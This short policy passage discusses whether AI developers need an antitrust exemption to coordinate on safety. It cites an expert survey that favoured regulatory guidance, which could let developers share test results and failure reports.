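A formal exemption from antitrust law would give companies more certainty, but it could protect agreements that have little to do with safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Regulators could state plainly that developers may share test cases, error rates and reports of failed tools. If the public wants every developer to delay a model whose monitor fails, a legislature can require it, so the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.
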